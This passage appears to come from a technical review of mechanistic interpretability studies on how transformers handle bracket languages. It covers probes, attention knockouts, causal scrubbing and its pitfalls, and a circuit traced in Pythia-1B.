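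*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) added a causal test on the same languages. The models had one layer with four heads and a 64-dimensional hidden state, and they predicted the full set of legal next brackets without error on validation strings. Singh removed from the final hidden state the direction that mattered most to the depth probe, then passed the result to the output layer. The share of strings with correct predictions at every position fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

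This shows that the output layer uses depth, but the task all but requires it to. The layer is linear and has to separate counts of zero from counts above zero for every bracket type, so it must rely on directions that distinguish them, and a good depth probe will find similar ones. Singh also takes the sharp collapse as a sign that no alternative encoding compensates for the loss, but only the output layer remained after the intervention, so no later component could have compensated.

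The all-or-nothing score magnifies the damage too. Singh proposes intervening in the middle of the network as the next step.

### Models that also need the bracket type

With 20 bracket types and proper nesting, depth no longer determines which closer is legal. Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(20, 10), with residual streams of width 16, 32 or 64. The largest had 135,424 parameters. Each model trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 strings from a set of 10,000, so each string appeared about 6,400 times. They also trained models of width 64 on four harder variants, with up to 40 bracket types and maximum depths of up to 18.

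They looked for depth, distance and the stack top. Distance is the number of steps between two tokens in the parse tree, so the outer brackets of `([{}])` are two steps apart. The distance probe follows one that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019 to find the structure of English sentences in a model's word vectors. They read the stack top directly from the second layer's attention, which requires no fitting, and also trained a classifier to predict it from the residual stream.

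The test strings came in three sets: one like the training data, one with longer strings and one with deeper nesting. These are the results for the base model of width 64.

| Probe and measure | Like training | Longer strings | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, correlation | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Depth, R² | 0.44 | −2.20 | −1.00 |
| Distance, correlation | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Distance, R² | −0.17 | −1.98 | −1.18 |
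| Stack top, classifier accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the true values, whatever their scale. R² compares the probe's errors with the errors from always guessing the average, and a negative value means guessing the average would have been better. On longer strings, the depth probe's typical error grows from 0.8 brackets to 4.8. Sharma and colleagues prefer correlation because the new test sets have larger depths, which inflates the errors even if the probe still ranks positions roughly correctly.

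The distance probe is poor even on familiar strings. Its correlation is 0.35, so its predictions would account for only 12% of the variation in distance after the best possible rescaling. This is weak evidence that distance can be decoded, and removing the probe's directions may leave most of the information about distance in place. Depth is a fairer test because its probe reaches an R² of 0.71 to 0.89 in the harder variants.

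### Blocking the stack-top edge

The attention maps look like Yao and colleagues' construction. The first layer spreads its attention widely, and the second puts at least 98% of its weight on the stack top, compared with the 1.3% to 1.7% that uniform attention would give. The pattern appears within the first 5,000 training steps and stays nearly perfect on longer and deeper strings.

Sharma and colleagues do not state explicitly which token makes the prediction. They describe the head as attending from a closing bracket to the stack top, and also to the "matching opener", but the stack top and that closing bracket's own opener are different tokens. The descriptions agree if the matching opener belongs to the *next* closing bracket. In `([{}])`, the model has to predict the final `)` when it reads `]`. The stack top is then `(`, which is also the opener that `)` will match.

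This interpretation also explains why they call closing brackets the reading positions. If a pair encloses other brackets, the token just before its closing bracket is always another closing bracket. The model therefore makes every long-distance prediction at a closing bracket, immediately before the one it is predicting.

Blocking the stack-top edge lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average across the harder variants, while blocking a random edge lowered it by 0.014. The table shows the results for each variant, with accuracy after blocking calculated as the original accuracy minus the reported drop.

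| Language | Weight on stack top | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing among the closers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 0.986 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 0.983 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 0.990 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 0.983 | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

With the edge blocked, the models do about as well as if they picked a closer at random. Picking at random from all brackets, including openers, would score half as much. So the models apparently still predict closers and have lost only the bracket type, which the stack-top edge should carry. Inflated weights on the other tokens may have added to the errors, but they don't seem to have caused a general breakdown.

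The heatmap alone did not show whether the model depended on this pattern. The head's values might have carried no information about bracket type, or a second route might have supplied it as well. In either case, blocking the edge would have done little harm. The knockout did substantial harm, so the edge is necessary and no other route replaces it.

The random edges are a poorly matched control for the damage, but their small effect is some evidence against an algorithm like Wen and colleagues' uniform attention.

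Patching locates the transfer at the same step. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opener and kept the cases in which the model then predicted the wrong closer. They then copied the clean residual stream into the corrupted run at five points: after the embedding and after each of the four components. Patching at the predicting position never restored the correct closer at the first three points and always restored it at the last two.

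The architecture guarantees the full recovery, as they acknowledge. The informative result is that no recovery occurs before that point, which means the first layer hasn't already copied the bracket type to the predicting position.

They also patched the three positions on either side and found negligible recovery. That range is too short to reach an opener ten or more tokens back, so these patches don't show where the type information comes from. The swap also leaves depth unchanged, as their depth probe confirms, so the patching results can't show whether the model needs depth.

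### Removing depth and distance

Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy in the harder variants. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed subspaces of increasing size and, for comparison, random subspaces of the same size. The table shows the change in accuracy, with the spread across runs.

| Directions removed | From the distance probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.000 ± 0.000 | −0.197 ± 0.169 |
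| 4 | −0.006 ± 0.017 | −0.301 ± 0.185 |
| 8 | −0.015 ± 0.028 | −0.485 ± 0.258 |
| 16 | −0.316 ± 0.447 | −0.625 ± 0.262 |
| 32 | −0.458 ± 0.458 | −0.751 ± 0.220 |
| 64 | −0.931 ± 0.024 | −0.959 ± 0.018 |

Two random directions matter more than the two chosen ones, likely because the final vector has to keep 20 closers apart in 64 dimensions, so most directions carry some information about bracket type. Tree distance is unrelated to bracket type, so the probe may have picked out directions that the output layer doesn't need.

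The result is clear for removals of up to eight directions. At 16, the spread across runs is almost the maximum possible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that average, so the removal must have had almost no effect in some runs and destroyed nearly everything in others.

In the last row, removing the probe's directions does slightly less harm than removing random ones. Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that the model doesn't use distance in a higher-dimensional form, but the gap can't show anything about distance. The residual stream has only 64 dimensions, so removing any 64 independent directions leaves nothing. The small gap must have another cause, such as rounding or an incomplete set of probe directions.

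The choice of accuracy measure is also a problem for the depth result. Long-distance accuracy counts only positions where a closer comes next, so it doesn't test whether the model can detect an empty stack. It also barely detects failures to apply the depth limit. A model that stopped applying the limit would wrongly give openers some probability, but that probability would be divided among 20 or more types. The correct closer would still rank first unless the model gave opening at least 20 times the probability of closing. A model could therefore use depth to enforce the limit and still show no drop in accuracy when it loses the depth information. The total probability on illegal openers would be a better test.

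### A variable that the model must use

The same method has a small effect even for the stack top. When Sharma and colleagues removed the residual-stream direction they had found with their stack-top classifier, accuracy fell far less than when they blocked the attention edge. They conclude that the model uses the stack top in the attention pattern and not in the residual stream.

The model must use the bracket type that the head writes into the residual stream at the predicting position, because the output layer has no other source for it. The patching experiment shows this, since copying that vector restores the answer. If the model still identifies most bracket types after this information is supposedly removed, it is more plausible that the removal was incomplete than that the model doesn't use the information. Telling 20 bracket types apart generally takes many directions, so the model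 can lose one and still identify most of them.

The model certainly uses the stack top, yet removing the probe's direction for it does little harm. The method can therefore miss variables that the model uses, so a small effect for depth or distance is weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.

### Where the geometry matters

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that the probe's directions play a role earlier in the computation. They translated the directions into the second-layer head's query and key spaces, removed them there and recomputed the attention weights. The weight on the stack top fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 when they removed 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. The head normally puts about 0.98 there, so it kept only a fifth to a tenth of its usual weight on the correct bracket.

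Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also did serious damage. Keeping only these directions was harmful too, so the lookup needs both them and other information.

Yao and colleagues' construction would behave this way. Once its head has fetched the bracket type, the choice among closers no longer depends on depth, so removing depth from the final vector would leave the predicted closer unchanged. Removing it from the queries or keys would make the head attend to the wrong position. Sharma and colleagues write that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable geometry. The experiment therefore narrows their headline claim to the step after the lookup, where choosing a closer doesn't depend on the probe's directions. The lookup itself does seem to depend on them.

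It is unclear how specific this dependence is, because the paper reports no random baseline for the query and key removals. Random removals from the residual stream did a lot of damage, and removing half of a head's dimensions could disrupt its attention whatever those dimensions encode. The result also doesn't separate depth from distance.

Swapping a variable's value between two inputs would be more informative than removing it, because we can predict which wrong answer the swap should produce. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, did this with transformers that add one to a binary number. The textbook algorithm has three variables: the digit to copy, the carry and the new digit. They searched for a subspace for each variable and exchanged its contents between two inputs. The output changed as the algorithm predicted in at least 95% of cases, while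 controls based on a wrong algorithm stayed at chance (50%).

For brackets, one could run the model on `([{}`, where the depth is 2, and replace the depth code in the head's query with one from a prefix of depth 1. If the head uses depth as in the construction, its attention should move from `[` to `(`, and the model should predict `)` instead of `]`. General damage to the head would be unlikely to produce this result consistently.

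### A model that used the first layer

To see whether training always produces the same solution, Sharma and colleagues trained three more models on Dyck-(20, 10) and two more on Dyck-(40, 18) from different random seeds. They report that one of these models reached similar long-distance accuracy with a specialised head in the first layer instead of the second. They do not explain how it works.

It can't be the same lookup moved one layer earlier. In the first layer, the vector at each position contains only the token and its position, so the score between two positions doesn't depend on what lies between them. Compare the prefixes `{}([]` and `{[()]`. Both have `{` first, `(` third and `]` last, but the stack top is `(` in the first prefix and `{` in the second. A first-layer head reading from the last position gives `{` the same score in both prefixes, and the same is true of `(`, so it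 can't score the stack top above the other bracket in both.

This model must therefore use another method, perhaps collecting several brackets in the first layer and distinguishing between them in later components. That doesn't undermine the knockout results for the other models.

### Subject and verb

Sharma and colleagues then trained the same architecture on simple English templates. Each sentence has a subject and up to three prepositional phrases, as in "the key to the cabinets", followed by a marker where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. The nouns in the phrases are singular or plural at random, so only the subject determines the correct verb. Models from four seeds reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy regardless of the number of phrases.

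In three of the four models, blocking the second layer's edge from the verb marker to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. In the fourth, part of the information about the subject passed through the first layer, so destroying the model's performance required blocking attention to the subject in both layers. A researcher who tested only the second layer would have wrongly concluded that this model didn't need to attend to the subject.

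The experiment supports the result about attention better than the result about unused variables. A probe could read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy on all test sets, but the model needs that variable. The other probe, for the number of prepositional phrases, failed badly on unfamiliar sentences, with an R² of −12.3. Sharma and colleagues say that this repeats the gap between decodable and used variables, but they report only probe scores, which can't show that a model ignores a variable.

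Steady accuracy rules out copying the grammatical number of the nearest noun, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut based on position, although they say it does. If the subject always comes first, as it does in the usual English order, a head could find it by attending to the start of the sentence, without using the sentence's structure.

They acknowledge that both tasks depend on finding a single token, which may favour sharply focused attention. They expect that the difference between the variables that can be decoded and those the model uses could be smaller on a task that combines several variables.

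### Why attention is sharp here and varied elsewhere

These sharp, fairly consistent patterns contrast with the varied ones that Wen and colleagues found in models with the same number of layers and heads. In an earlier workshop paper, *(Un)interpretability of Transformers* (Wen et al., 2023), they reported that standard training leads to very different solutions even under severe limits on the architecture. Using a small model therefore doesn't guarantee a single pattern. Position encodings don't explain the contrast either, because Wen and colleagues found varied patterns with and without them.

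The number of bracket types and depths is a more promising explanation, as the widths of the two constructions suggested. Wen and colleagues' proof that every balanced pattern can work requires the first layer to give each combination of opener type and depth its own vector, and these vectors must be linearly independent. Dyck-(2, 4) has 8 such combinations, so even a small residual stream has room for them. Dyck-(20, 10) has 200, but a residual stream of 64 numbers can hold at most 64 linearly independent vectors. A more compact code might still work, but the proof doesn't guarantee that uniform attention can solve the task at this width. A head that retrieves one bracket at a time doesn't need the vectors to be linearly independent.

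Failing to predict the bracket type also raises the training loss more when there are many types. If a model correctly predicts a closing bracket but gives each type equal probability, it loses 0.69 units of log-probability with 2 types and 3.0 with 20, compared with a model that also predicts the type. An attention head that retrieves the type accurately therefore reduces the loss more when there are many types, and long training gives the model more opportunity to develop one.

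The contrast may partly come from what the two groups measured. Sharma and colleagues report how much attention weight falls on the stack top when the model needs to look it up. Wen and colleagues compare whole attention maps, including rows where the last token is an opener. At those rows the model already has the type it needs, so two heads can attend to different places without affecting the prediction. Two of Sharma and colleagues' models could therefore agree almost perfectly on the rows that Sharma's group measured and still differ a good deal by Wen and colleagues' score.

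Wen and colleagues also compared more models (40) than Sharma and colleagues, whose account of the sharp pattern is based on about ten models of width 64, plus the seed that used the first layer. Training one architecture on both languages, and changing the number of bracket types and the maximum depth separately, would show which of these differences matters.

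## Can a complete explanation of a bracket classifier be tested?

Sharma and colleagues tested one attention edge or one variable at a time. Even if every such test succeeds, other components may also contribute to what the model does. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. It replaces every activation that should be replaceable if the explanation is right, then measures how much worse the model performs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) and tried it on a small transformer that classifies strings of round brackets as balanced or unbalanced.

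### How causal scrubbing works

The researcher first writes the explanation as a graph. Its nodes are variables a person can understand, such as "the string has as many openers as closers", and its arrows show which variables depend on which. The researcher then draws a second graph of the model's computation and matches each variable to a part of the model, treating any unmatched part as unimportant.

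Such an explanation permits two kinds of replacement. If a head's output depends only on whether the counts are equal, its output on one string should be interchangeable with its output on any other string that gives the same answer. If a component is unimportant, its output on any string at all should do. The algorithm makes both kinds of replacement throughout the model:

1. Draw a reference string at random and note its correct label.
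2. Start at the model's output. For each important component that feeds into it, draw a new string at random from those on which the matching variable has the same value as on the reference string.
3. Treat that new string as the reference for the component's own inputs, and repeat step 2 until reaching the tokens.
4. For the unimportant inputs to a component, use activations from a string drawn without any restriction.
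5. Compute the output from this mixture, and calculate its loss against the label from step 1.

If two later components read from the same head, each gets its own copy of the head's output, and the copies may come from different strings. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many reference strings. The procedure tests only whether strings that are equivalent under the explanation are interchangeable in the model, not whether an activation encodes a variable in a particular way.

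The scrubbed loss needs a scale, so the Redwood researchers compared it with the losses under two trivial explanations. If everything matters, no replacement is allowed and the loss is the model's own. If nothing matters, the model's outputs can be shuffled among the strings. The score is

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}.$$

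A score of 100% means that scrubbing did no harm on average, and 0% means that it did as much harm as shuffling the outputs.

### A classifier with two tests

The classifier has three layers, each with two attention heads and an MLP. It has no causal mask, so each position can attend to tokens before and after it. The input is a string of up to 40 brackets between a start token and an end token, and the model gives its answer at the start token. It is 99.99% accurate on random strings of even length, about 26% of which are balanced. The researchers tried to explain only its performance on these strings.

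With one bracket type, the two conditions for balance are a count test (equal numbers of openers and closers) and a surplus test (no prefix has more closers than openers). Redwood's model appears to process the string from the right, so its surplus test requires that no suffix has more openers than closers. If the counts are equal, the two versions of the surplus test agree, because a surplus of closers before some point means an equal surplus of openers after it.

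The string `())(` has two of each bracket but isn't balanced. From the left, its depth goes 1, 0, −1, 0, so closers outnumber openers after the third bracket. The model is thought to use the share of openers, $p$, from each position to the end of the string.

| Position | Suffix | Share of openers, p | 2p − 1 | Surplus of openers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `())(` | 2/4 | 0 | no |
| 2 | `))(` | 1/3 | −1/3 | no |
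| 3 | `)(` | 1/2 | 0 | no |
| 4 | `(` | 1/1 | 1 | yes |

The string passes the count test because the share at position 1 is exactly one half. It fails the surplus test because the share at position 4 is above one half. The count test is also necessary, because it alone rejects `()))`, which has no surplus of openers anywhere when read from the right.

The proposed explanation assigns these steps to particular components. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer.

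| Component | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Head 0.0 | computes the share of openers from each position to the end |
| MLPs in the first and second layers | convert the shares into pass or fail |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 | copy the count result from the first bracket to the start token |
| Head 2.1 | checks the surplus results at all positions and writes the outcome to the start token |

This is close to the counting classifier that Yang and colleagues describe, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also seem to check that the first bracket is an opener. This check is logically redundant, since a string that starts with a closer must fail one of the other tests. For example, `)(()` has equal numbers of openers and closers, but its last three brackets contain more openers than closers.

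### What the attention patterns show and leave out

At an opener, head 0.0 spreads most of its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones, regardless of which brackets are there. In a heatmap, this looks like a filled triangle above the diagonal. The triangle shows which positions the head averages over, but not whether it copies different vectors from openers and closers.

The researchers therefore multiplied the input at each position by the head's value and output matrices. Openers and closers produced vectors in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995 (−1 would be exactly opposite). If $\mathbf u$ is half the difference between the opener's vector and the closer's, the head's output is approximately

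$$p\,\mathbf u-(1-p)\,\mathbf u=(2p-1)\,\mathbf u.$$

This is zero when the counts are equal and points along $\mathbf u$ when openers outnumber closers. The analysis covers only the head's output at openers, but that is enough for the surplus test because a surplus of openers, counted from the right, always first appears at an opener. The restriction to openers may also help explain the separate check on the first bracket, because the count result could be less reliable if the string starts with a closer.

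Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry information from the first bracket to the start token. By the time they read it, the vector at the first bracket's position also contains the share of openers in the whole string, which head 0.0 wrote there and the MLPs processed. Someone who looked only at the heads' attention might conclude that they check only whether the string starts with `(`. Attention heatmaps would also leave out the step that turns the share into a pass or fail, because the MLPs perform it and have no attention pattern.

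Head 2.1's attention pattern is more informative because the head attends mostly to positions where the surplus test fails. If it averaged evenly over 40 positions, a single failure would get only a fortieth of the weight. Focusing on failures lets a single one determine the head's output. But the heatmap can't show whether other heads detect the same failures.

The researchers estimated how much heads 2.0 and 2.1 each contributed towards a "balanced" answer. Head 2.0 should have favoured "balanced" on strings that fail only the surplus test, because these strings pass the test it handles, but it favoured "unbalanced" on about half of them. Initial evidence suggested that head 1.1 detects some surpluses and writes this information to the first bracket's position, where head 2.0 reads it. The explanation left out this route.

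### Scoring successive explanations

The first explanation they scrubbed covered only the direct contributions of heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 to the final vector at the start token. The table shows one possible set of replacements for the reference string `())(`, using the version that includes the check on the first bracket.

| Contribution | What the new string must have in common with `())(` | Possible string |
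|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | equal counts and an opener first | `(())` |
| Head 2.0 | equal counts and an opener first | `()()` |
| Head 2.1 | a surplus of openers in some suffix | `((()` |
| Everything else | nothing | `))))` |

The model never processes `())(` in this run, and two of the four replacement strings are balanced. If the explanation is right, the combined vector should still produce "unbalanced".

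The researchers ran each experiment on 2,000 scrubbed inputs, with these results:

| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matters (the original model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing matters (shuffled outputs) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| A: count test and surplus test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: A with the check on the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C: B with the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 specified | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
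| D: B with the inputs to head 2.1 specified | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| E: D with a corrected share of openers | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| F: C and E combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The change from A to B shows how scrubbing can improve an explanation. Under A, the algorithm could take a head's output on `)(()` and insert it into a run on a balanced string, because both strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. But the head's output differs between the two, so the replacement introduced false evidence of imbalance. Adding the check on the first bracket ruled out such replacements, and the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers noted that A's score of 88% alone would not have revealed that anything was missing.

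Explanation C specifies where the count result comes from. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 may now depend only on whether the first bracket is an opener and on head 0.0's output at that position. The algorithm replaces these two inputs separately, so it can take the opener from a string with unequal counts.

For comparison, the researchers replaced head 0.0's output on this route with its output on random strings, which still recovered 84%. They considered the difference from 88% significant, but most of C's score evidently doesn't depend on whether it describes head 0.0 correctly. Other parts of the model, including the whole surplus test, could still be used to classify the strings.

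A further test split head 0.0's output into the predicted $(2p-1)\,\mathbf u$ and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with one from random strings. The loss was 0.53, almost the same as before. This supports the claim that head 0.0 encodes the share of openers along one direction and that the remainder has little effect on the count result.

Explanation D fit the model less well. It implies that head 2.1 uses only a pass or fail from each position, so the algorithm can combine inputs from up to 40 different strings. One misleading input can make the head signal a surplus. The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61, and these strings account for nearly all of D's average loss.

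The researchers traced part of this problem to the attention of head 0.0, which also gives some weight to brackets before the current position. If that weight is $b$, the corrected share is

$$p'=b\,p_{\text{before}}+(1-b)\,p_{\text{after}}.$$

In `((((()`, the last two brackets have a share of one half, so position 5 passes the original surplus test. The four brackets before it are all openers, so with $b=0.2$ the corrected share is $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5=0.6$, and the position fails. Under D, the algorithm could insert this position's activation into a balanced string as a pass, even though the model treats it as a failure. The corrected share prevents this and raised the score from 77% to 84%. The researchers also proved that the corrected surplus test agrees with the original whenever the counts are equal, so the complete algorithm still classifies every string correctly.

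The full explanation, F, combines both sets of details and has a loss of 1.22, close to the sum of the losses for the count route (0.53) and the surplus route (0.68). A single run can mix activations from up to 51 strings.

One of the researchers later gave the final score as both 80% and 72% in the same comment. The correct score is 72%, because the formula gives 1 − 1.22/4.30 for a loss of 1.22. A score of 80% would require a loss of about 0.86. Redwood Research also reports 72% in its summary.

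### How much does a score of 72% mean?

A model that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability of "balanced" has a loss of

$$-0.26\ln 0.26-0.74\ln 0.74=0.573.$$

This is less than half the loss of the fully scrubbed model. The constant guess would score 87% on the loss-recovered scale. Explanation A scores only slightly higher, B clearly higher, and the full explanation much lower.

Scores on this scale look high because shuffled outputs are a very poor baseline. The original model is extremely confident, so shuffling its outputs gives confident wrong answers on 39% of strings, with an average loss of about 11 per error. The researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, and a constant guess doesn't reproduce them.

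They also argued that a loss above 0.573 doesn't make the explanation worthless. Scrubbing preserves the model's confidence even when it introduces errors, and the loss penalizes confident errors severely. One of them expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs to more moderate probabilities would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess, but they did not report testing this. The fully scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the explanation captures some of what the model computes. A critic replied that results worse than a constant guess need very extensive justification before others should care about them.

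A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author could not say how useful a partly correct explanation is, though it would have been tempting to call one that scored about 95% basically correct. Even 95% would need careful interpretation on this dataset, where a constant guess gets 87%. The author suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. For the bracket classifier, one could use the imperfections in head 0.0's attention to predict which strings the classifier will get wrong.

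Others worried that causal scrubbing is too strict because it makes every permitted replacement at once. One of its developers replied that anyone who claims a certain internal structure must predict that these replacements will do no harm. If performance falls, something in the claim is wrong or missing, although this leaves open how serious a moderate fall is. In a later review, an author still regarded the measure as the most reasonable available, but said the team had stopped working on interpretability partly because of the poor scores. Another commenter pointed out that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had done well on the same kind of test.

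### When wrong explanations pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and colleagues tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they used causal scrubbing to test each of the 24 possible orders as an explanation of it. The method ranked these explanations sensibly. The correct order had no loss, swapping the first two digits made no difference, and orders that misdescribed more of the additions generally had higher losses.

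They also found false explanations that passed. In one example, the correct answer is the exclusive or of two bits, but the program always returns the first bit. The false explanation is that it returns the second. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random.

| Input | Correct answer | Program's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
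| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the program better on two inputs and worse on the other two. These changes cancel, so the average loss is unchanged and the false explanation recovers all of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on each input, which would expose the problem here. Another option is to compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's, but one of the method's developers objected that this would also penalise an explanation for leaving out random noise that has no effect on average performance.

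This kind of cancellation hardly affects the bracket results. It requires inputs on which scrubbing lowers the loss, and the bracket classifier's average loss is only 0.0003, so scrubbing can lower it very little.

The bracket experiments did produce a misleading gain in another way. Head 2.1's input at each position is a sum of several components' outputs. When the researchers changed explanation D so that these outputs could come from different strings, its score rose from 77% to 84%. The changed explanation is more specific and should not score higher, since it permits every replacement that D permits and more. The researchers concluded that the gain was spurious. Mixing outputs from several strings had diluted the stray signs of imbalance that had lowered the score under D.

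Scheurer and colleagues propose using an adversary, a person or program that chooses which permitted replacements to make. Here the adversary could take all the outputs at a position from the same string, which would bring the score back to 77%. More generally, an explanation could be scored by the worst set of replacements it permits. They think this would have caught their examples of cancellation, but they expect this score to be less informative about how wrong an explanation is.

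Another limitation is that causal scrubbing can distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function only to the extent that the explanation specifies their intermediate steps. If an explanation has a single node for "sort this list", the test can't show whether the model uses quicksort or mergesort. An explanation that gives the steps of quicksort as separate nodes can fail the test if the model uses mergesort.

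In explanation B, for example, "the surplus test fails" is a single node. A model could compute it from the share of openers, as proposed, or by cancelling matched pairs and checking whether an opener remains. Both methods give the same result on every string, so B's score of 93% doesn't show which one the model uses. Explanations D and E specify the result at each position but score lower, so the best-supported explanation of the surplus test gives the least detail about how the test works.

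Even a detailed explanation is tested only on the strings in the dataset. If two variables always agree on those strings, the algorithm permits the same replacements for both, so explanations using either one get the same score. The Redwood experiments used only random strings and left out the deliberately difficult ones in the training data. The model does worse on the difficult strings, and the scores don't show whether the same explanation would account for its behaviour on them.

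## How do pretrained language models close brackets?

The small models in the previous sections were trained only on bracket strings or simple templates. A pretrained language model learns to close brackets while learning everything else in ordinary text and source code, so it's much harder to guess which components are responsible. Ji and colleagues traced the computation in Pythia-1B and describe a stack that the model builds and then reads in stages. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, examined seven other models and describe something closer to a vote, in which many components promote different answers and few are reliable.

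### Five stages in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues used standard interpretability methods to identify a circuit that could serve as a reference for testing a theory about the geometry of the loss. They gave the model `Brackets:` followed by a string of brackets. The strings had either two bracket types and a maximum depth of 10 or four types and a maximum depth of 16.

The researchers first zero-ablated each of the 144 components. They also restored components one by one to an ablated model until 80% of the original logit difference had returned. These experiments identified candidate components but not their roles. To assign roles, they used attention patterns to see where each head reads from, probes to find where variables become decodable, and path patching to trace which components depend on which. They also used direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the model's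 final matrix to show which closing bracket that output makes more likely.

The result is a circuit of 26 components. In the table, L7H2 means head 2 of layer 7, with both numbers starting at zero, so it is the third head in the eighth layer.

| Stage | Components | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP of L0, all eight heads of L0 | encode the token and mix in information from earlier tokens |
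| 2 | MLPs of L1 to L5, L1H1, L2H1, L2H5 | update the stack |
| 3 | L7H2, L7H4, L7H5, L9H4, L14H1 | read the type of the stack top |
| 4 | MLP of L11 | turn the type into a closer |
| 5 | MLPs of L13 to L15 | shape the final prediction |

Part of the first row follows from the architecture. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer all read the same input, so the first MLP receives only the current token and can only look it up. The other roles are empirical claims. The last row is surprising because, on average, these three MLPs lower the model's preference for the correct closer. Removing the relevant part of any one of them raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

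The number 26 is best treated as approximate. The main tests of the circuit involve 11 reading heads, including all five in the table except L7H5. On strings with two bracket types, 13 components were enough to recover 80% of the fully trained model's logit difference.

### A stack written as a sum

The central claim is that the second stage writes the contents of the stack into the residual stream. Ji and colleagues fitted a simple code for it:

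$$\hat h=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(o_i+e_{i,\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d$ is the depth, $o_i$ marks slot $i$ of the stack as occupied, and $e_{i,\sigma_i}$ gives the type of the bracket in that slot. After `([{}`, the code is $b+o_1+e_{1,(}+o_2+e_{2,[}$. With six slots and four types, the code takes up 24 dimensions. Each slot uses one dimension for occupancy and three for type, since the four type vectors in a slot sum to zero.

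This sum resembles the output of Wen and colleagues' uniform head, which also adds up one vector for each open bracket, labelled with its depth. Yao and colleagues' construction stores only the depth and fetches a single bracket type when needed. Pythia-1B seems to do some of both, since it writes a sum and later heads look for the top of the stack.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the model uses this code by fitting it on one set of strings and removing its directions on 384 new strings. They did the same for the three dimensions that distinguish the logits of the four closing brackets. As controls for each test, they removed five random subspaces of the same size.

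| Directions removed | Removed from | Closing accuracy | Share of logit difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.4% | 1 |
| Stack code | the 5 MLPs and 3 heads of stage 2 | 14.8% | 0.37 |
| Random | the same components | 58.4–62.6% | 0.97–1.02 |
| Closer directions | 11 reading heads and 4 later MLPs | 39.3% | 0.48 |
| Random | the same components | 60.4–61.8% | about 1 |

Accuracy drops by about three quarters without the stack code, so the model depends on something in those 24 dimensions. However, the random control is weak, because 24 random directions contain on average only about 1% of whatever a component writes to Pythia-1B's 2,048-dimensional residual stream. In the 64-dimensional models of Sharma and colleagues, removing even two random directions visibly hurt performance. A stronger control would remove 24 directions that carry as much of the components' output as the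 stack code does but encode something else.

The two measures also give different estimates of how much was lost. Over a third of the logit difference remains, so the model still tends to rank the correct closer above a wrong one. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from openers or other tokens becoming the top prediction. This would make sense because the code also contains slot occupancy, which amounts to depth, and depth could help determine whether the model closes a bracket at all.

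Removing the closer directions is a less demanding test. By definition, these directions separate the closing brackets' logits, so removing them from a component deletes its direct contribution to the choice of bracket. The experiment shows that these 15 components together supply about half of the logit difference, but it doesn't show how they determine the right bracket type.

As another check, linear classifiers trained on the residual stream at layer 5 identified the bracket type in the stack's bottom slot 79% of the time and in the fourth slot 50% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Removing the stack code from the MLPs of L1 to L5 reduced these figures to 45% and 21%, while removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most about two points in any slot. The removed directions therefore encode bracket types. But even in the intact model, linear classifiers recovered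 the stack only imperfectly.

### How much do the named variables preserve?

The removals show that the model needs the stack code. Ji and colleagues also tested how much of the behaviour is explained by their variables for the current token, the stack, the position and the closers. They restricted 24 components to the four subspaces for these variables, replaced the output of each first-layer head with its average at each position, and let the remaining 112 components run normally. This preserved 76.3% of the logit difference on new strings.

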